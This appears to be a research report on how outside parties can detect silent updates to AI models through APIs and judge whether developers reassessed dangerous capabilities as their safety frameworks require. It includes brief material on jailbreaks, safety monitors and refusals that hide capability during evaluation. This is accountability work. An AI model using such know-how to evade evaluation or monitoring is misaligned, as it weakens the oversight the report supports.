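Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, so they have to compare the API's current output with its earlier output. They also can't use methods such as the rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025), which requires a local copy of the reference model. For models that act as agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's choice of tools instead of its text.

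### Log-probabilities and border inputs

Before choosing a token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. Detecting a change from these log-probabilities takes far fewer requests than detecting it from sampled answers, which show only the tokens the model chose.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. After ten requests on each date, it averages the log-probability of each token and calculates:

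S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens the API returned, and ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two dates. The same shuffling procedure tests whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Chauvin and colleagues tested a method for detecting changes on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 were to open-weight models and one was to xAI's Grok 4.

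The study detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those versions stable, although small changes could have fallen below the study's strict threshold for reporting.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The method uses temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature zero a model should always choose its top token, but if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny computing fluctuations can tip the choice either way. A prompt that produces such a tie is called a border input. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which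 the model gives the same answer every time.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent random short prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. They sampled each of these 50 times as a reference, and for each later check sent five of them three times each. Several prompts are necessary because, when two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a prompt a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

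The table compares the tests, newest first. AUC is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first row comes from the 2026 paper and the rest from the 2025 paper, which used fewer models.

| Test | What the API must offer | Answers per check | AUC | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | Lowest temperature setting | 5 prompts × 3 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
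| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 prompt × 10 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| MMD on text | Text only | 25 prompts × 10 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | Text only | 100 prompts × 10 | 0.88 | $332 |

The costs are not quite comparable, because the border-input figure covers a complete check every hour, while the others appear to cover one answer per prompt per hour. Ten log-probability samples an hour would cost about $1.40 a year. The text-based MMD test is expensive only when used for continuous monitoring. A single comparison costs about 33 cents at the same prices, so an outsider who knows the date of an update and has outputs from both versions can easily afford it.

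The border-input researchers monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI had publicly logged one of these changes, a redirect from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. But the researchers could not find border inputs on every endpoint, and the method failed on two reasoning models where the API hid the reasoning.

Neither of the cheap methods would work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers its most capable model, because OpenAI does not offer log-probabilities or custom temperatures for it. Outsiders can only compare the model's text or tool choices.

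Fingerprinting identifies which known model an API is serving. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that detecting a substitute model is a different problem from detecting drift in a model that keeps its name. Drift is usually the more relevant problem for incremental updates.

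Interest in the subject grew with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which used thousands of queries to compare versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues note that the versions were explicitly different, so the study did not uncover a silent update. A later project, DailyBench, ran benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

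### False alarms

An hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. In their 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum.

Changes in hardware or software can also cause false alarms. A model's log-probabilities vary slightly with the chip that runs it and the other requests processed at the same time. A good test treats this variation as noise, but a permanent move to new hardware or software can look like an update to the model. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged, but a sensitive test might still have flagged a change that day.

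Bugs can also change how a deployed model behaves. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic took weeks to detect them.

A test that detects quantization has correctly found a change, but quantization rarely makes a model more capable, so the model usually doesn't need reassessment.

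Routing makes changes harder to detect mainly in chat products. ChatGPT has sent sensitive parts of conversations to a different model from the one the user selected, and it switches paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model when they reach their limit. A tester who samples lightly one week and heavily the next could reach that limit and mistake the smaller model for an update. Testing through the API avoids most of these problems.

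System prompts can change overnight. OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality this way in January 2026, and three times in 2025 users of X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third. API providers may also add default system prompts or adjust sampling settings without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a model with a range of legitimate configurations. Changing a setting tends to shift all the answers slightly, whereas secretly sending some requests to another model produces a few very unusual answers.

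Safety filters can block or cut off an answer that the model would otherwise have given. For example, OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra with a separate monitor that can stop a conversation during agent work. Harmless prompts trigger these filters less often, and they are enough to detect most changes to the weights.

Before attributing a change in behavior to a model update, an outsider should repeat the test on another day and from another account, then check whether the provider's other models changed at the same time. If several did, the cause is more likely to be infrastructure than a model update.

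### From a changed output to a reassessment trigger

These tests show that a model's outputs changed, but not that a dangerous capability increased or that the update met a reassessment trigger. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a test sensitive enough to detect training on one conversation will flag many updates that don't matter for safety. For example, OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which made its follow-ups less like teasers, could produce a clear result in a test that compares text.

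Estimating a gain in capability requires testing the capability itself, because the size of the difference in outputs does not measure it. Among third-party versions of Llama models, Gao and colleagues found some whose outputs differed more from the original's than those of an entirely different model did.

The tests can also miss changes that matter. A higher limit on thinking time could make a model much better at hacking without changing the first token it outputs. Tests that used only text prompts would not have detected the improvement in GPT-6 Sol's vision. An outsider who finds no difference therefore can't conclude that the developer had nothing to reassess.

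A positive result gives an approximate date for the change, which determines which version of the framework applied. It also lets investigators ask the provider about a specific change. In the summer of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about such changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

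## Estimating from public signals whether a trigger was crossed

An outsider who knows which rule applied and when a model changed still has to estimate whether the change was big enough to require reassessment. Public evidence is often enough to judge whether an update could have crossed a compute trigger, such as Anthropic's old 4x rule, but rarely enough to prove that it did. Time limits are easier to check, provided the developer has disclosed when it last did a full assessment.

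### The signals and what each is worth

The table ranks eight public signals, with the most useful first.

| Rank | Signal | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time since the last full assessment | Whether a time limit had expired | Developers seldom publish the date of the assessment |
| 2 | Benchmark gains in risk-relevant domains | Whether a dangerous skill improved | Models outgrow the tests, and safeguards can hide ability |
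| 3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | The rough size of an overall gain | It measures general ability |
| 4 | METR time horizons | The rough size of a gain on long tasks | They cover fewer models |
| 5 | Estimates of training computation | Whether the developer trained a much larger model | Figures for closed models are mostly guesses |
| 6 | The developer's own claims | What the developer believed about the update | The developer chooses which results to show |
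| 7 | Knowledge cut-off date | Whether the pretrained model is probably new | It doesn't measure the size of a gain |
| 8 | Price and speed | A hint of how the developer made a variant | They depend on costs and competition |

Tests in risk-relevant domains most directly measure the capabilities the frameworks are meant to catch. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a point release, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs conducted by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had completed the attack. With so few runs, the difference between two successes and three means little. But GPT-5.5 completed an attack that no OpenAI model had completed before, which is a good reason to ask about reassessment, whatever happened to its general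 scores.

Scores can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. This checkpoint got stronger cyber results and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Anyone comparing two scores should therefore check which version produced each.

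METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It is useful because most people can picture a two-hour task more easily than an index score. It also bears directly on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, under which Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached either of its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. That test applied to the capability thresholds, not the reassessment trigger, so a model could need a new assessment long before its horizon reached two hours.

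Outsiders can rarely find reliable figures for training computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) needed families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and known amounts of computation, but they had enough data for only three, all generations of Meta's Llama. Even an exact figure would not account for better algorithms or the full effect of post-training.

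A developer's own claims are selective. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the test and ran the simulations, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the model improved, but better evidence of how much OpenAI believed it had. A developer that advertises a big improvement will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to consider the update significant.

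A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A later cut-off suggests that the developer trained a new base model or continued pre-training the old one, while an unchanged cut-off suggests that it did only new post-training. The distinction matters most under the narrower reading of Anthropic's 4x rule, which counted an update with the same pretrained base as 1x. However, a developer can teach a model recent facts without otherwise improving it.

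Price and speed are weak signals of whether an update crossed a trigger. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon that costs about 17% less per task. Google could have cut the cost by making the model smaller, running it more efficiently or accepting less profit, and only the first would involve different weights. A much lower price is mainly a reason to ask whether a release is a distilled or quantized variant.

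### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one measure of general capability. It is the most practical starting point for estimating a gain because it puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In its current form, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

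Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

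Only the differences between scores on Epoch's index are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon. Ho and colleagues also found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. Each measure is therefore a useful check on the other, although they may share some errors.

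Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch describes the index as an independent product. The connection is relevant when using the index to judge a Google model, but the code is public, so others can check the calculations.

### Converting index points into effective compute

The following example is this report's own calculation, not one by Epoch or OpenAI. It starts by assuming that the computation used to train frontier models grows 5x a year and that algorithms become 3x more efficient each year.

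1. Multiply the two rates. Effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year.
2. Find how long a 4x gain takes. The answer is ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about 6.1 months.
3. Find how far the index rises in that time. At 15 points a year, it rises about 7.7 points.

A gain of 7.7 points on the index is therefore a rough equivalent of Anthropic's 4x trigger. By the rule of thumb for METR horizons, it would also roughly triple the length of task a model can complete. For any other gain, the formula is:

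K = G^(Δ/r)

K is the increase in effective compute, G is its annual growth, Δ is the gain in index points and r is the number of points the index rises in a year.

The figure of 15 points a year is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models since April 2024. In a later analysis using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since September 2024. The assumption about algorithms is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. If that factor is 6 instead of 3, effective compute grows 30x a year, and a 4x gain takes 4.9 months.

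### The GPT-5 series

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and improved it through a series of point releases. The table shows the formula's results for four of these models, assuming that effective compute grows 15x a year and index scores rise 15 points a year. The dates and scores come from Epoch's September 2026 data.

| Model | Release date | Index score | Gain over the previous row | Gain over GPT-5 |
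|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 153.3 | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 156.5 | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 158.7 | 1.5x | 4.8x |

None of the three steps comes close to 4x, so no model in the series would have crossed a 4x trigger measured against its immediate predecessor. Together the steps amount to about 4.8x in 259 days, and GPT-5.5 would have been the first model to cross the trigger if GPT-5 were the baseline. If GPT-5.2 had received a full assessment and become the new baseline, GPT-5.5 would count as only 2.6x.

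No 4x rule applied to OpenAI at the time, so the calculation shows only how much the answer depends on the baseline, not that OpenAI missed a required assessment.

The size of each step also depends on which releases the table includes. Adding GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5, would hardly change the steps. Adding GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 156.2, would shrink the step to GPT-5.4 from 1.8x to about 1.05x. The gain over GPT-5 is more informative because it stays the same however many releases the table includes in between.

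Comparisons should also use the same type of model. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and comparing it with the standard GPT-5 would raise the apparent gain from 4.8x to 8.3x. Part of the difference would come from comparing a Pro version with a standard one.

### How sensitive the result is

Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1x to 50x a year, depending on the model family and the statistical uncertainty. The next table varies only algorithmic efficiency and keeps the assumed growth in training computation at 5x a year.

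| Efficiency gain per year | Time needed for 4x | Index points needed for 4x | Largest single step | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (no progress) | 10.3 months | 12.9 | 1.4x | 2.5x |
| 3x | 6.1 months | 7.7 | 1.8x | 4.8x |
| 6x | 4.9 months | 6.1 | 2.1x | 7.1x |
| 50x | 3.0 months | 3.8 | 3.4x | 24x |

Even the largest single step stays below 4x across the whole range, but the total crosses 4x only if algorithms improve by at least 2.2x a year, which is likely but not certain. Because the total ranges from 2.5x to 24x, reporting it to one decimal place is useful only for showing the arithmetic.

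The index adds uncertainty through both its scores and its annual rise. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5, which translates into a gain over GPT-5 of 3.2x to 7.9x under the original assumptions. (GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score.) A December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives an interval of 13 to 18 points for the annual rise, which produces a total of 6.1x at 13 points and 3.7x at 18.

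A second method avoids guessing how fast training computation grows. Ho and colleagues assume that, for models built with the same methods, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation:

C = k ln F + b

F is the training computation, b reflects the quality of the algorithms, and k is the gain from more computation. k averaged 0.168 across the three Llama families. On the same scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The 0.84 gap between them corresponds to 20 points on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points. Quadrupling computation therefore adds 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23 units, or about 5.5 points.

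By this method, the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is about 8.7x. The values of k for individual Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives totals from 6x to 21x. Even so, no single step exceeds 3.2x. This supports the first method but is not fully independent of it, because both rely on the same kind of benchmark data. The value of k also comes from just 12 older models, none trained to reason at length, and Epoch has since changed how it fits the index.

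Together, the two methods make it likely that the whole series gained more than 4x and that no single update did. An outsider could reasonably publish that conclusion about a developer bound by a 4x rule if they stated the assumptions. Claiming that a particular update gained 3.8x or 4.2x would go well beyond the evidence.

### Why the conversion may fail

The conversion treats every gain as if it came from more training computation or better training methods. But much of the recent progress has come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch, the index rose 14 points a year at the frontier for reasoning models and 6 for others. At 6 points a year and the same 15x growth, a 4x gain would raise the score of a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4.1 by about 3 points. Effective compute probably grew faster for reasoning models, because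 it is implausible that the same multiple adds more than twice as many points for one type of model as for the other. That would make 3x too low an estimate of reasoning models' efficiency gains.

It is also unclear whether post-training counts. OpenAI could have produced some of the GPT-5 releases by further training the same base model, in which case their index gains would not count under the narrower reading of Anthropic's rule.

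A general index is an imperfect substitute for tests of biological or cyber skill. Benchmark scores do correlate well even across domains, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a model that improves in mathematics and coding has probably improved elsewhere. But the exceptions matter most for safety. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall capability would predict.

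Cybersecurity is a clearer example. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. At 15x a year, seven months of progress equals about 4.9x, which exceeds Anthropic's old trigger. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the cyber trend but about a month behind the general one, so the general index would have understated its cyber progress.

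Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to calculate such scores for particular fields. These field-specific scores are the better choice where they exist, but they cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, not biology. For biological weapons, an outsider has to use the general index or whatever results the developer publishes.

A model's score can change after its release because Epoch re-estimates all models and benchmarks together as new results arrive. On the 2025 paper's scale, Claude Opus 4 was 0.39 units below GPT-5, equivalent to an index score of about 140.7. In the September 2026 data, it scored 143.0. Different test settings may explain some of this 2.3-point shift, but a shift of that size corresponds to about 1.5x, as much as the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Anyone relying on the index should save a dated copy of the data and take both scores from the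 same edition.

Saturated tests cause a different problem because they shrink the score gap between strong models. Epoch gives the ARC-AGI benchmark a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an index score of 145.4 should get 50% on it, and a model 2.2 points better should get 61%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are a similar distance apart, but their expected scores are 91% and 94%. A few flawed questions could hide a difference that small. To limit this problem, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, but harder tests are not always available. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Axios quotes a warning from Stanford that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

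Safeguards can also distort an outside test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, when evaluators used it through the API, refused prompts that its safety filters flagged. Evaluators could count these refusals as failures or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. A dangerous-capability test needs to measure what Fable 5 could do without the filters, and neither option does that. The error is probably largest in cybersecurity and biology, where the safeguards are strictest.

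Finally, the formula assumes that each index point represents an equal amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of the points depends on modeling assumptions, as it does for IQ scores. This is a good reason to avoid reading much into small differences or comparing models far apart on the scale. The problem matters less for the GPT-5 example, which covers less than nine points and a single developer.

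Anthropic could in principle avoid some of these problems because it has far more data. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch publishes, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

### Triggers without a number

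An estimate of effective compute can still help an outsider judge a developer's decision under the current discretionary triggers. If an update to a Claude model brought an estimated 8x increase in effective compute, twice the old trigger, Anthropic would struggle to argue that the update was not "significantly more capable", although the estimate would not prove a breach.

The general index is much less useful for OpenAI's "plausible chance" test, which depends on how close the model was to a particular threshold. A model just below the High threshold in cybersecurity could cross it with a 1.2x gain, while one far below could gain 5x and still not reach it. Estimates should therefore rely mainly on domain tests. For GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute's result is a better guide than the model's index score.

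### The time trigger needs only two dates

To check whether a six-month limit was exceeded, an outsider needs the date of the last full assessment and either the release date or a later date when the developer still had not reassessed its models. The check doesn't require an index, scaling law or estimate of algorithmic progress.

Suppose Anthropic's six-month limit had applied to the GPT-5 series, that GPT-5 was the last fully assessed model, and that the six months began with its release. The limit would have expired on February 7, 2026. GPT-5.2 came out 126 days after GPT-5, within the limit, and GPT-5.4 came out after 210 days, past it. The time trigger would therefore have required a new assessment one release earlier than the estimated compute trigger did, and that conclusion would have been much harder to dispute. GPT-5.2 would have fallen outside the limit only if the six months had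 begun about eight weeks or more before GPT-5's release.

The date of the last full assessment is usually not public. Developers publish release dates, but they may not disclose when they finished testing or whether the tests were a comprehensive assessment or a preliminary check. If OpenAI had fully assessed GPT-5.2 in December under the same hypothetical rule, the next assessment would have been due in June 2026, and both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have been on time.

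An outsider can sometimes estimate when a developer last ran a full assessment by using the release date of the last model with published results from one. If the next release came more than six months later and the developer disclosed no other assessment in between, the outsider has good reason to ask for the actual assessment date, though the time between releases does not by itself prove that the developer missed the deadline.

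## What system cards, addenda and missing cards can show

Developers rarely publish the date of their last full assessment, but their system cards and addenda often reveal whether they tested an update for dangerous capabilities at all. Much of the text in these documents concerns other things, such as how often a model produces hateful or sexual content. The following procedure helps to separate the relevant parts from the rest:

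1. Find every document that covers the version in question, and save a dated copy of each.
2. Go to the section on the safety framework, which OpenAI usually calls "Preparedness".
3. Read each area of risk separately, because a developer may have retested one and skipped another.
4. Note what the developer discloses about its tests, and write "not stated" for anything it leaves out.
5. Trace any result carried over from an earlier model to the document with the actual scores, and list what has changed since.
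6. Check again a month later for late documents and edits.

### What a reader needs to confirm reassessment

An outsider needs eight pieces of information. OpenAI has disclosed most of them in one card or another, so publishing them is clearly practical.

- The exact snapshot tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an addendum from August 6, the company distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use at the same time in different products.
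- The test dates, which help establish whether a time limit had expired and which rules applied.
- The framework version. In the original card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) identified them as the first launch under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
- The baseline model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.
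- The trigger that the developer checked, and the result. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the developer thought new tests were required.
- The dangerous-capability tests that the developer reran, with scores. The August addendum covers six biological tests that OpenAI repeated and one that it skipped.
- The elicitation effort. For o3, OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolding, and also trained a "helpful-only" version that would answer unsafe requests.
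- The person or group that made the decision. For o3 it was the Safety Advisory Group.

Refusals can hide a model's ability, so elicitation needs particular care. For one set of biology questions in the August addendum, OpenAI also reported what the scores would be if every refusal counted as a success. With that adjustment, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.97%, above the 80% threshold. OpenAI also ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort but ran its content-safety tests on the same models at the lowest setting.

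### Statements in order of strength

The table ranks the usual statements by how strongly they indicate that a developer reassessed an update. Two of the quotations come from the August addendum and three from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| Statement | Example | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full new results | "3 out of 4 evaluations are above our indicative thresholds" | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | The developer ran the tests, and readers can compare the scores with the thresholds |
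| Trigger checked and not met | "do not have a plausible chance of reaching a High threshold" | OpenAI on GPT-5.1 | The developer considered the question and reached an answer |
| No more capable than an assessed model | "similar capabilities to July release across several intelligence evaluations" | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | The developer compared general ability and inferred the rest |
| Safeguards carried over as a precaution | "we are continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" | OpenAI on GPT-5.1 | The developer kept its protections, with or without new tests |
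| Content-safety scores only | "updated baseline safety metrics for these new model versions" | OpenAI on GPT-5.1 | The developer tested what the model is willing to produce |
| No document | None | None | Nothing about testing |

A statement that a trigger was not met, such as the one in Anthropic's addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, is more useful than a general claim of similarity because it answers the question in the framework. It also commits the developer to a specific claim that a leak or an investigation could later disprove. The statement is much stronger if the developer says it ran tests to reach that conclusion, and stronger still if it names the tests.

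The ranking concerns evidence of reassessment, not safety. Keeping strict safeguards on an untested model could protect the public better than removing them after a weak test. A developer that already treats a model as High has little reason to keep testing whether it is High. The remaining question is whether the update might have reached the next level, Critical.

The August addendum contains several kinds of statement, so each risk area needs to be read separately. In biology, OpenAI reran all four tests for the High level and two of the three for Critical. It skipped the third because both models needed to pass a majority of the three to count as Critical, and the first two results were already below their thresholds. This reason is sound because the third score could not have changed the outcome.

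OpenAI published new cybersecurity results, but they came from checkpoints that preceded the final models. It did not run its tests for AI self-improvement. In explaining why, OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its July version and does not mention Luna, although its conclusion covers both models. The conclusion probably holds for Luna because it is the smaller model, but OpenAI does not make that argument.

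### Reading the GPT-5.1 addendum

OpenAI's four-page GPT-5.1 addendum, published on November 12, 2025, covers GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. All 100 scores in its tables, 40 of them for the new models, concern disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) or images. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.747 on harassment, down from 0.815 for its predecessor, and 0.684 on mental health, up from 0.466. These figures help judge how the model responds to ordinary users, but they don't show whether it could help someone build a weapon.

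One three-sentence paragraph covers dangerous capabilities. The first sentence describes how OpenAI assessed GPT-5, so it is not evidence about GPT-5.1, though a hurried reader could easily think it was. OpenAI then states that it continues to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology and chemistry and to apply the corresponding safeguards. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it reports that tests of "near-final checkpoints" showed no plausible chance of reaching High.

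| Item | What the addendum contains |
|---|---|
| Snapshot tested | Unidentified "near-final checkpoints" |
| Test dates | Not stated |
| Framework version | Not stated, though version 2 was in force |
| Baseline model | The GPT-5 predecessor models |
| Trigger and result | No plausible chance of High in cybersecurity or self-improvement; nothing about Critical in biology |
| Tests rerun | Some in cybersecurity and self-improvement, with no names or scores; none mentioned in biology |
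| Elicitation | Not stated |
| Who decided | Not stated |

The phrase "plausible chance" comes from the framework's test for a covered deployment, so OpenAI apparently had the right question in mind. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology since that model's launch, so the relevant threshold there was Critical. The addendum doesn't state how close GPT-5.1 was to that threshold, which leaves readers to assume it was far below.

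That assumption is reasonable because GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 on the Epoch index, and OpenAI presented the update mainly as more conversational and better at adjusting its thinking time. By its own account, OpenAI appears to have retested GPT-5.1 in two areas and carried over its classification in the third. The addendum is evidence of a partial reassessment, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI didn't publish the test results.

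### Tests on an earlier checkpoint

Developers often continue training while the tests run, so the tested model may differ slightly from the one customers receive. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI based its cybersecurity findings on "near-final, representative checkpoints". It said it had added no training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the final models.

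The assurance is helpful but narrow, because it concerns only the purpose of the training. Further training in ordinary programming could unintentionally make a model better at finding security flaws. The addendum doesn't specify how much training took place after the tests or whether OpenAI repeated any cyber tests on the final models. Late changes can matter, as the AI Security Institute found with two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

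OpenAI's approach to o3 was better. It ran automated tests throughout training and then, according to OpenAI, a "final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates". METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, so its results have the same limitation as the August cyber results, but readers could at least compare them with OpenAI's tests of the models it planned to release. A final sweep can leave out some slow experiments as long as it is broad enough to reveal whether the last weeks of training changed anything important.

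### Late and edited documents

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the addendum covering the update 24 days later, on October 27. Anyone who checked in between would have correctly reported that no addendum existed, and would later have had to correct the record. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a better-known case, was also late. A late card doesn't prove that testing was late, because the developer may have finished its tests before release and written them up afterwards. Test dates in the card would show whether it did.

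Developers also edit cards after publishing them. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its card contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reported that the company deleted the sentence within hours, for reasons that remained unclear. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also noted that it was missing from the updated card. OpenAI had promised in its beta framework, then in force, to evaluate all frontier models. The deleted sentence could have put GPT-4.5 outside that promise, and someone who reads only the later version would not know it had been there. The original card did include capability evaluations, so the deletion did not conceal a lack of testing.

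Older cards can change too. In April 2026, a year after o3's release, OpenAI added a section to the web version of the o3 card, and part of it discusses GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI labelled the section with the date it was added, and the account of how it tested o3 is the same as in the original PDF. But the web page gives the card's publication date as March 1, 2024, while the PDF has the correct date, April 16, 2025. Anyone who used the web page's date to work out which framework applied would choose the beta instead of version 2.

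A change log makes edits to a system card easier to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one, with six entries from its first month. In one entry, OpenAI discloses that it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. The entry doesn't include the old scores, so a reader still needs a saved copy of the earlier card to see how large the error was.

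### Results inherited from another model

Developers often apply one model's results to a closely related model. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but does more computation in parallel before answering. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it judged that the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

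Because the weights are identical, this is reasonable for many tests, but not all. On the Epoch index, GPT-5.5 Pro leads the standard GPT-5.5 by more than GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4. A developer that would retest a point release because of its improved abilities has just as much reason to retest a setting that improves them by a similar amount. OpenAI's policy of testing Pro in selected cases is sensible if those cases cover the areas where the standard model came close to a threshold.

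Carrying results over is sound when all of the following are true:

- The new version has the same weights as the assessed model, or performs worse on tests of the same dangerous skill.
- It has no new tools, and no more time or computation to work with.
- The assessed model was well below the threshold.
- The original tests are recent enough that better elicitation would not change the result.

In an appendix to the Astra card, OpenAI explains that it did not test GPT-6 Luna against the Critical level in biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. The High tests mostly cover troubleshooting laboratory procedures, while the Critical tests cover biological design and prediction. Results for other models suggest that a model that scores higher on one set does not reliably score higher on the other.

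| Test for the Critical level | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
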